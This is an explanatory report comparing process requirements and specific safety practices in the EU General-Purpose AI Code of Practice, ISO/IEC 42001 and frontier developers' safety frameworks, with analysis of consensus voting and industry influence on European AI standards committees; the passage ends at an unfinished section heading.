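# Specific safety practices versus process requirements in AI codes of practice and consensus standards

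## What separates a process requirement from a specific practice, and who writes each?

Codes of practice and standards for artificial intelligence set out how a developer should handle the risks of its systems. They fill the gap between a law's usually general wording and a company's decisions about testing, security and release. In the European Union, two kinds of document can spell out what the AI Act of 2024 means for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which experts chosen by the European Commission drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The other is the consensus standard, which a recognised standards body adopts once no important interest group keeps opposing it on a substantial point. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard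 for managing AI within an organisation.

Both documents consist of rules, but rules can bind a company in quite different ways, as the example of model weight theft clearly shows.

### One risk, three rules

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without its developer's safeguards. A rule-maker who wants to prevent this could write "manage information security risk", "encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security", or "withstand a stated class of attacker".

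"Manage information security risk" is a *process requirement*. It requires an organisation to have and run a procedure, but does not fix what the procedure must decide or achieve. The organisation appoints someone to be responsible, lists the threats, picks its controls and reviews them periodically. Two organisations could both meet the requirement this way, even if one moved its model weights to an isolated network and the other concluded, in an equally well-kept risk register, that passwords were enough.

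A *specific practice* is a named act that an outsider can check, such as "Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security." An attacker without the key would need roughly 2^256 operations, or about 10^77, to break encryption of this strength, far more than any computer could perform. An inspector can examine the storage system to see whether it meets the 256-bit figure. The wording comes from the Code's security appendix, which softens it with the phrase "as appropriate." Both appear in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

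A *performance requirement*, such as "withstand a stated class of attacker", sets a result or level and leaves the means open. For example, if the rule names a criminal group with ten skilled people and a million dollars, the company can use encryption, isolation, guards or all three, as long as its defenses would stop that group.

Scholars of regulation drew much the same distinctions long before AI safety codes existed. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classed regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring firms to analyse their risks and make internal rules about them. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage and, despite its name, covers steps to follow as well as machines to install. Performance-based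 regulation intervenes at the output stage, by specifying what firms must attain or avoid.

Food safety regulation shows how much a planning rule can leave to firms. Since 1996, American meat and poultry processors have had to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. The regulators gave examples of hazards and responses, but the firms chose the limits. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals left even more to firms, requiring them to write plans for using less of the chemicals but not to follow those plans. A process requirement in the sense used here is somewhat stronger, because the organisation must carry out its procedure as well as write it down.

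### Two tests for any rule

The three labels are useful, but real clauses mix them, and a numerical rule can look stricter than it is. Two tests help. A rule passes the outsider test if an outsider can tell whether the company followed it without judging whether what the company did was adequate. It passes the level test if it fixes a level of safety.

The encryption rule passes the outsider test but fails the level test because it sets the strength of only one protection. A company has to decrypt weights to run the model, so an employee with the right access, or an intruder on the right server, may be able to copy them unencrypted, however strong the disk encryption is. The attacker rule passes the level test, but it passes the outsider test only if everyone has agreed beforehand on how to measure the result. If a simulated break-in fails, that is some evidence that the real group would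 fail too, but reasonable people can disagree about how much. Coglianese and Lazer argue more generally that performance standards depend on the government's ability to monitor the outputs it regulates.

The outsider test is hard to apply to process requirements. An auditor can confirm that a risk register exists and that a committee met in March, and in that narrow sense "hold an annual security review" is as checkable as "encrypt the disk". But the auditor can't establish whether the company managed the risk without judging whether its measures were adequate. The test should therefore apply to the part of a rule that is supposed to make the model safer.

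Prompt incident reporting shows why one test is not enough. Measure 9.3 of the Code requires signatories (providers that have signed up to it) to send the authorities an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, except in exceptional circumstances. Such breaches include the exfiltration of model weights. Checking compliance mostly means comparing two dates, although the earlier one is in the company's own records. But a company could comply fully with this rule even if its weights were stolen repeatedly, as long as it reported each theft on time.

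| Rule | Kind | Passes the outsider test? | Passes the level test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage information security risk | Process requirement | Only as to whether the procedure exists and runs | No |
| Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security | Specific practice | Yes | No |
| Withstand a stated class of attacker | Performance requirement | Only with an agreed way of measuring | Yes |
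| Report a theft of weights within five days | Specific practice | Yes, given the date on which the company learned of it | No |

Reporting rules still have value. Regulators learn from the reports, and managers who know they must write one may take more care. Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure rules by their purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the regulatory goal, and the regulator can mandate either the means or the end. If the aim is to make managers attend to the harm their firm does, a disclosure rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation. A five-day reporting deadline can therefore take the form of a specific practice, while any benefit comes from improving the company's management.

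### How a standards body reaches consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national bodies, the standards organisations of their member countries. Their joint directives set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). A proposal for a new standard needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to write a working draft. The draft then goes to the national bodies as a committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment it receives. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, or the committee abandons the project.

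The directives take their definition of consensus from an older ISO/IEC guide. Consensus means general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to consider everybody's views and reconcile the arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition, which depends on whether an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. If it counts, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. Sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and where the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds majority may be enough.

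After consensus, the national bodies vote on an enquiry draft and then, usually, on a final draft. To pass, each draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one vote. A group of countries with just over a quarter of the votes can therefore block a standard, but a single company cannot.

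*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC turn a request from the European Commission into a standard. National delegations prepare the drafts in a joint technical committee. An annex maps each requirement to the legal provision it supports, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping. The national standards bodies then vote on the draft. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*, which has a legal effect that other standards lack.

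Under the ISO/IEC directives, the default voting and comment periods for a standard add up to 38 weeks: twelve for the proposal, eight for one committee draft, twelve for the enquiry and six for the final vote. This total excludes drafting time and assumes a single round at each stage. Committees can shorten or skip some steps, but they probably add rounds more often.

### How the experts wrote the Code

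The Commission didn't have that long, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) presents the Code as an interim measure for the years that European standards might take. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of these models, so this is close to an inside account. The AI Office ran the process over eleven months. Thirteen appointed experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing. The process produced three drafts and a final text.

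The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security Chapter describe themselves as independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. Their chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They assumed it would apply to five to fifteen providers.

Participants commented on the code of practice and the chairs decided what to write, with no equivalent of the rule that a quarter of the votes can block a draft. But the chairs' own statement mentions difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", and they took in feedback from providers, among others. Prović notes that earlier drafts included whistleblower provisions and that the final version refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect staff outside the Union. The chapter still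 includes a promise not to retaliate, but as an example of a healthy risk culture. On the day the code was published, the chairs recommended a dedicated reporting channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protection was too limited.

Companies also had power because they could decline to sign. Drafters who want signatures have to consider what companies will accept, even if nobody gets a vote. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported within weeks that Meta had declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

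### What each document does in law

The Code rests on Article 56 of the Act, which provides for codes of practice and requires that risk measures in them be proportionate to the risks. For the Safety and Security Chapter the duties themselves stand in Article 55(1), and there are four. Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate their models in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
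- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The last three follow the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, and the first follows CSET's summary.

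None of the four duties on the list includes a number. "Without undue delay" might mean two days or two months, and two honest engineers could interpret "adequate" cybersecurity very differently. The Code can explain what these phrases mean in practice, but it cannot add a fifth duty. A practice unrelated to evaluation, risk, incidents or security therefore has no place in the chapter, however sensible. Some of the text's apparent caution may result from this limit rather than from pressure by companies.

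Article 55(2) gives providers ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". If they follow a harmonised standard, they get a *presumption of conformity* to the extent that the standard covers their duties. Article 40 contains the general rule behind this presumption. A provider that takes neither route must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Bisconti and Galisai explain the presumption as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still comply, but it can point to a shared method whose adequacy others have already examined instead of defending its own approach in detail.

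Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, but it only lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", which is a weaker protection. People often confuse the two. CSET, for example, wrote that the Code itself offers a presumption of conformity and called this a strong incentive to sign. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission that published the Code also supervises the providers, and it would be strange for it to distrust signatories that follow the Code. Prović expects companies that don't follow the Code to face closer scrutiny, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But in a dispute, a signatory would have a weaker defence than a company that followed a cited standard.

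The other difference is that the Code's role is temporary. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) puts the start of the Commission's enforcement a year later. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covers those duties. The committees would then take over writing the rules from the experts, which matters a good deal if committees do write weaker rules.

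### The claim under test

Critics of governing AI through standards claim that consensus produces weak process rules and that expert drafting produces specific requirements.

A committee can adopt a text that some participants reject, as the definition of consensus shows. The usual argument for the first half is that every participant must accept the text, but the argument works even if a minority can block it. Suppose a draft standard said that an outside laboratory must test each model before release. Companies that already arrange such tests would have no complaint, but the others would keep objecting and lobby their home countries' delegations. They could block the draft by winning over only a little more than a quarter of the votes. If the clause instead said that each organisation "shall determine the need for external testing", hardly anyone would have a reason to oppose it, because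 every company could carry on as before. After several rounds of such changes, the standard would still require procedures but would no longer name specific acts.

The case for expecting specific practices from appointed experts is that they have to listen to companies but do not need their agreement. They can therefore write down the practice they believe in, with a deadline or a threshold attached. The link to the Act then gives companies a reason to accept a rule they would have voted down.

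Consensus committees can produce extremely exact documents. The Code's own security appendix names 802.1X authentication, a method of controlling access to a network that was developed by the IEEE, a consensus standards body. Engineers there agreed on the method down to the format of the messages. It is plausible that consensus makes requirements less specific, but if so, it must do this only on certain subjects, such as how a company should run itself or how much risk is too much.

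The choice between specific practices and process requirements may depend mostly on the subject matter, and little on the drafting procedure. Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology-based rules suit sectors where firms are alike and their methods stable, and that performance rules suit harms the government can measure cheaply. They find the case for management-based regulation strongest where neither condition holds, though its benefits are only potential until firms take the public goal seriously. Advanced AI seems to fit that case, since its methods change by the month and its harms are rare and hard to measure in advance. Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards covering AI in general cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They think such standards should specify processes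 and forms of evidence, and leave the thresholds to standards for particular uses.

If committee procedure is what makes the standards vague, the experts who wrote the Code, which covers the same risks, should have named specific acts and fixed levels. Their text should be vague in much the same places if the cause is the subject itself. Evidence from the Code's first weeks gives some support to both explanations. Prović calls the Code more prescriptive than earlier frameworks, citing its templates and timelines, but the comparison is with voluntary commitments and government guidance such as the G7's Hiroshima process, not with ISO standards. Prović also observes that the Code requires state-of-the-art safety mitigations without specifying them. CSET thought the chapter went far beyond current industry practice but noted that providers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

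The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets that a regulator could have used to score a company. The chairs warned that the final version would not contain any either. They had given up this form of specificity and made the reporting commitments more precise instead.

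## What must a developer do to meet an AI management-system standard?

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is a good test of the complaint about consensus standards because a company can be certified against it. A joint committee of ISO and IEC prepared the standard, which the two bodies published in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, from a sole trader to a laboratory training the largest models. India later adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

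ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management-system standard*, which covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, manages risk, audits itself and improves. It has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that follows one of those already has many of the required processes. The committee wrote in the introduction that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes".

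Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO texts follow the same convention. In ISO/IEC 42001, most of the concrete detail comes after "should" or "can".

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements begin in clause 4 with the organisation's context. The organisation must identify the external and internal issues that affect its use of AI, and decide whether climate change is one of them. It must also determine whether it acts as a developer, a provider or a user. It lists the parties with an interest in its AI and decides which of their requirements it will address. Then it sets the boundary of its management system, and the rest of the standard applies only within that boundary.

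Clause 5, *leadership*, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, supply resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must commit the developer to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. The developer must communicate the policy to staff, but has to make it available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

*Planning*, in clause 6, contains most of the rules on risk. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable and define a risk assessment method that gives comparable results each time. It must estimate the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and societies, estimate the likelihood "where applicable", and compare the result with its criteria. If a risk needs treatment, the organisation must choose controls and write a plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. The organisation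 must also carry out an impact assessment that covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The organisation sets the risk criteria itself. No clause limits how much risk it may accept or requires anyone outside the organisation to agree. A note refers readers to two other standards for advice on how much risk to take, but notes are not binding.

The remaining clauses cover carrying out the plans. Under *support* (clause 7), the organisation must ensure its people are competent, control its documents, and decide what to communicate, when and to whom. *Operation* (clause 8) requires it to run its planned assessments, repeat them at planned intervals or when something significant changes, and verify that its treatments work. *Performance evaluation* (clause 9) adds monitoring, internal audits by impartial auditors and periodic review by top management. Under *improvement* (clause 10),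 an organisation that finds a failure to conform must correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary for privacy professionals, data protection officer Henry Davies called the standard "light on detail" and noted that organisations are free to decide what they monitor and measure. He thought this would suit companies that were already building their own frameworks and disappoint those that wanted a complete template.

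The standard requires companies to act as well as document. A company that discovers that a safeguard has failed and does nothing about it breaches clause 8, and an auditor can find the breach in the company's own records.

### The 38 controls, and how to leave one out

Annex A lists 38 *controls*, which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. They fall into nine areas.

| Area | Controls | Example of a control |
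|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the computing resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document potential impacts on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define testing measures and criteria for their use |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
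| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Use systems according to their intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among the parties |

None of the 38 controls contains a deadline or a numerical limit. Most require the organisation to define, document or assess something, but a few come closer to requiring a specific practice. One control on the system life cycle requires the organisation to keep event logs, at least while the AI system is in use, and an outsider could check this without judging the quality of the logs. An outsider could also check whether the organisation has a channel for reporting adverse impacts.

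An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks its list against Annex A for missing controls and adds its own if necessary. It records the necessary controls in a *statement of applicability*, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave a control out if, for example, its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

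This process is somewhat circular, because the organisation assesses its risks against criteria it set itself and can then use that assessment to justify omitting a control. The auditor can object if the justification is missing or contradicts the organisation's other records, but would find it much harder to object that the organisation should have taken its risks more seriously.

Annex B offers about 25 pages of guidance on applying the controls and is much more concrete. For example, a channel for reporting concerns should offer confidentiality or anonymity and protect its users from reprisals. An organisation should also set release criteria, such as tests the system has to pass and approvals it needs. The organisation must consider this guidance when it chooses its controls, but the statement of applicability does not have to include a justification for ignoring any of it.

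### A frontier developer seeks certification

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and worries that someone could use it to help make a biological weapon. The company applies for certification. The standard does not name biological misuse. The examples in its guidance on societal harm include election interference, deepfakes and bias in criminal justice.

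An auditor could still raise the subject, because the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and its consequences for society. The developer could hardly call biological misuse unforeseeable when leading companies set thresholds for it in their own safety frameworks. The auditor could reasonably ask for:

- a statement of scope, to see whether the management system covers the model at all (clause 4.3);
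- an impact assessment that deals with the misuse (clause 6.1.4);
- a risk assessment that compares the estimated risk with the company's criteria (clause 6.1.2);
- the tests the company chose and its conditions for release, or its reasons for excluding those controls (Annex A.6.2);
- evidence that the people who did this work were competent to do it (clause 7.2);
- management's approval of the treatment plan and of the remaining risk (clause 6.1.3).

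A developer with no record of having considered the misuse should fail, at least if the auditor is paying attention.

As the standard is written, a company could pass with no outside evaluation of its model. The internal audit examines the management system, and the company may use its own staff for it. The guidance on testing lets the company choose its methods. Elsewhere, it recommends consulting outside experts "where necessary", but the company decides when that is.

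The developer could also pass without a published threshold. It must have criteria for acceptable risk, but these need not be numerical or public. It can share the results of its impact assessment with interested parties "where appropriate", and it defines who those parties are.

Two developers can get the same test result, respond differently, and both conform to the standard if they keep proper records. Suppose each runs a trial in which novices attempt a hazardous laboratory task, and in both trials access to the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. One developer's criteria treat a rise of more than 10 points as unacceptable, so it has to add safeguards or withhold the model. The other set its limit at 25 points and releases the model as it is.

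A developer may have to follow a specific safety practice under the standard if a law, a contract or its own procedures require it. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which would cover a law or contract that demanded outside testing. The internal audit must also check whether the developer follows its own requirements for the management system. If its procedures say that an outside laboratory will test every model, skipping the test is a nonconformity. Letting an auditor hold a frontier developer to a specific practice it has chosen is probably the most useful thing the standard can do for safety. However, the developer can also rewrite the procedure, provided that it does so in a planned manner.

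### What a certificate covers

Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), accredited bodies carry it out, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies to these bodies. Citing that standard, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a certificate attests to a documented, audited process, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system.

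The boundary drawn under clause 4 can be narrow. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certified "organisation" could be a single department of a larger company. A new firm may obtain a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures. A buyer therefore needs to read the certificate's scope before drawing any conclusion about a model.

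Among frontier developers, Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had achieved accredited certification "for our AI management system", which it described as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for the company since October 2025. Salesforce, a business software company rather than a frontier developer, named Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI as the products its certification covers, which gives customers rather more information than a reference to a management system does.

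Anthropic also publishes capability thresholds, but it does this under its own safety framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic handles a dangerous model, and better evidence that someone there is responsible for handling one and keeps records.

Other researchers have tried to fill this gap by adding a second assessment. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method for AI that controls physical machinery, such as robotaxis. It keeps the ordinary finding of conformity with the standard and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's technical security, so a company could conform fully and still get a poor diagnosis. The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts with ISO/IEC 42001, likewise takes assessors through one application step by step.

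It is too early to know much about what certification has changed in practice. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

### Why the EU wants standards of its own

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) without modification on 13 March 2026, and its members had until September to adopt it nationally. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard and not a harmonised one under the AI Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

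The main difficulty is that the standard and the Act cover different things, so a well-run company can still sell an unsafe product. The AIQI Consortium describes ISO/IEC 42001 as focused on organisational practices, whereas the Act targets the development and deployment of individual AI systems and emphasises product safety.

The mismatch extends to the definition of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. Product safety standards start from harm to people. ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by requiring organisations to consider consequences for individuals and societies, but they judge those consequences by their own criteria.

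The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have both a risk management system and a quality management system. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) cites a finding that ISO/IEC 42001 and two companion standards do not directly address the Act's specific requirements. But the paper finds essential elements of both systems in ISO/IEC 42001, and argues that a company that already follows ISO's approach to information security could add the standard with minimal effort.

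CEN and CENELEC have drafted separate standards for quality management (prEN 18286) and risk management (prEN 18228), where "prEN" marks a draft. Both cover the duties for high-risk systems, so even a finished version would replace the Code only if it also covered the duties for general-purpose models.

Bisconti and Galisai propose that a standard written for the Act import international clauses where possible and add precise European ones where the Act's requirements have no international counterpart. A provider would have to trace each hazard to a control, and each control to the test that verifies it. People organisationally independent of the developers would carry out adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These testers would not have to come from outside the company, since a separate team within it would qualify as independent. Where nobody knows the right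 threshold, the standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Much of this is still process, but some of the requirements are specific actions that an outsider could check.

### What companies' own frameworks add, and what they leave out

ISO's texts leave much open. A company's own safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, might leave less open. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management.

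ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes as a whole. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any field, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 23894 is only guidance, so a company can't be certified against it.

The companies' frameworks include more specific safety practices than the standards do. Microsoft's framework provides channels for reporting serious incidents and Anthropic's refers to incident procedures, while neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses incident reporting. OpenAI's framework mentions third-party evaluations and stress tests, which rarely feature in risk management standards. Microsoft checks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them, a practice that is also rare in general standards, according to the memo. The frameworks also describe safeguards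 that ISO/IEC 23894 mostly lacks, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages.

ISO/IEC 42001 does slightly better on incidents than the two standards in the memo because one of its controls requires a plan for communicating incidents to users. But it leaves it to the law whether the company must also tell an authority, and how quickly.

The standards are stronger on the reasoning behind a decision. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that organisations setting risk criteria consider how they will define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep measurements consistent, and account for combinations of risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks tend to set thresholds without explaining why they chose them. Anthropic was among the most explicit about its reasons, basing its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

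Aviation has a fully worked-out criterion that specifies both a severity and a frequency. Catastrophic failures, meaning those that prevent continued safe flight and landing, must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours. By contrast, AI companies' thresholds mostly describe a capability in words, such as that a model could help someone cause a certain kind of catastrophe.

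A capability is only one ingredient of risk. In the simplest case, the expected extra harm from a model is

number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success.

A laboratory test with novices gives some information about how likely an attempt is to succeed, but little about how many people will try or how many would die if one of them succeeded. The memo makes the same complaint more generally, that the frameworks seldom explain how test results translate into likelihood and severity. It is also unclear whether similarly numbered thresholds in different fields, such as weapons and automated AI research, represent similar amounts of risk.

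The companies can reasonably defend not giving numbers, because nobody has enough data on AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a rate, and an invented probability could be worse than an honest description. But even a rough range would let outsiders challenge the assumptions. The memo leaves the choice between qualitative and quantitative criteria to companies, but recommends that they justify it and explain how they handle uncertainty.

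The last difference concerns *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under ISO 31000, organisations should decide whether this risk is acceptable and do more if it is not. Some company frameworks also address it. Meta assesses residual risk before deciding on deployment, and Microsoft considers whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh it. According to the memo, however, such procedures are not consistent across companies. Companies also rarely explain in detail how they plan to implement their safeguards, although OpenAI sets out a plan for selecting them and judging whether they suffice.

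The memo compares only documents, and it repeatedly acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they publish. The documents also change at very different speeds. Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, while ISO reviews its standards every five years, which makes ISO/IEC 42001 due for review around the end of 2028.

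## Does consensus drafting push standards towards process requirements?

A consensus committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company decide on outside testing, deadlines and limits on risk. Critics infer that the drafting procedure shaped the text. According to their argument, usually called the *lowest common denominator*, if each participant can block any clause it considers too burdensome, the text will end up close to what the least willing participant accepts.

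### Five firms and one clause

Suppose five AI developers sit on a committee, and someone proposes requiring an outside laboratory to evaluate every model before release. Firm A would pay at most €100,000 per model, firm B €500,000, firm C €1 million, firm D €3 million and firm E €5 million. Each firm supports the clause if the evaluation costs no more than its maximum, and otherwise opposes it.

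| Rule for adopting the clause | Firms that must agree | Most expensive evaluation that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm has a veto | 5 | €100,000 |
| ISO/IEC vote: two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | 4 | €500,000 |
| Simple majority | 3 | €1 million |

In general, if *k* of *n* firms must agree, the limit is the (*n* − *k* + 1)th lowest ceiling. If A has a veto, the limit is A's ceiling. Under the ISO/IEC vote, a clause can pass with one opponent out of five but not two, so the limit is B's ceiling. Without A's veto, the most demanding clause that can pass therefore costs five times as much, but still far less than D and E would accept.

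A clause that lets each developer decide what outside evaluation it needs passes under all three rules, because no firm has to change its spending.

The model explains why the committee would set a low spending requirement better than why it would set none. Even with a veto, the committee could have required a €100,000 evaluation. Explaining pure discretion requires a further assumption, for example that the firms disagree about how to test as well as how much to spend, or that the chair prefers whatever wording ends the argument. Some firms may also want a strict rule. E already accepts expensive evaluations, so a €3 million requirement would cost it little and burden its rivals.

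The voting result also depends a good deal on who fills the seats. If A pays a consultant to take a sixth seat and vote with it, four of the six votes still favour the €500,000 clause. That is exactly two-thirds, but a third of the votes are now against the clause, so it fails.

### Who sits on the European committee

In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts their AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the committee's membership in *Bias baked in* (2025). The committee does not publish a list of members, so the investigation relied mostly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

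This count is rough, because the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%, depending on who the 57 uncounted experts were. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the membership at over 300. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants probably have more reason than academics to advertise a committee seat, because they sell their expertise. Still, the Commission accepted that industry supplies most of the participants, and described this as a functional feature of highly technical standards.

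The national bodies hold the votes, and industry is heavily represented in the few that publish their members. At BSI, the British body, more than half of the AI committee's 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, industry held 30 of 52 places. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. If those opinions carry over into the national votes, one employer could influence the votes of several countries.

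Corporate Europe Observatory chose its interviewees and allowed several to remain anonymous, so the most useful testimony comes from Sebastian Hallensleben, who spoke on the record as the committee's chair. He said that many stakeholders prefer standards that focus on best practice to ones that set enforceable requirements, and that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. An anonymous member of both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, said the reason was that requirements are expensive for industry, and that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations.

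That last complaint concerns a different weakness, which is that a recommendation can name a very specific act, as much of the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 does, without binding anyone. A committee can satisfy an unwilling firm by changing "shall" to "should" or by letting the firm set its own level. Both methods can appear in the same ISO/IEC document.

In one case, companies also failed to get what they wanted from JTC 21. According to the same expert, large technology firms pushed hard for the committee to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management system that the AI Act requires, but others objected that it did not fit the Act. The committee eventually agreed to review the text line by line, keeping what matched the Act and departing from the rest. In 2024 it also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024),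 for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs the secretariat.

Both members who want stricter requirements and those who want looser ones can block a text, so the likely result is delay. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The simple model leaves out delay because it assumes that firms lose nothing by rejecting a clause, but in Europe a company does lose something if it needs the standard to show compliance.

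Two academic critiques go further than the interviews. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue that well-resourced companies can shape technical standards to suit their commercial interests and so weaken protection for the people affected. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their report. They would leave the standards bodies in charge of standards that mainly aim to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety. For products that affect many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, they would have the Commission preside over the drafting and issue "common specifications" instead.

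*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, described JTC 21's standards as "procedure- and documentation-oriented" and proposed a public benchmarking institute that could take up the questions the committee avoided. This description comes closest to the claim that consensus drafting pushes standards towards process requirements, but it dates from March 2023, two months before the Commission formally requested the standards. Galvagna also had few interviewees and called her research inconclusive. Her description is better read as an informed expectation than as a finding from the finished texts.

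### The dispute of October 2025

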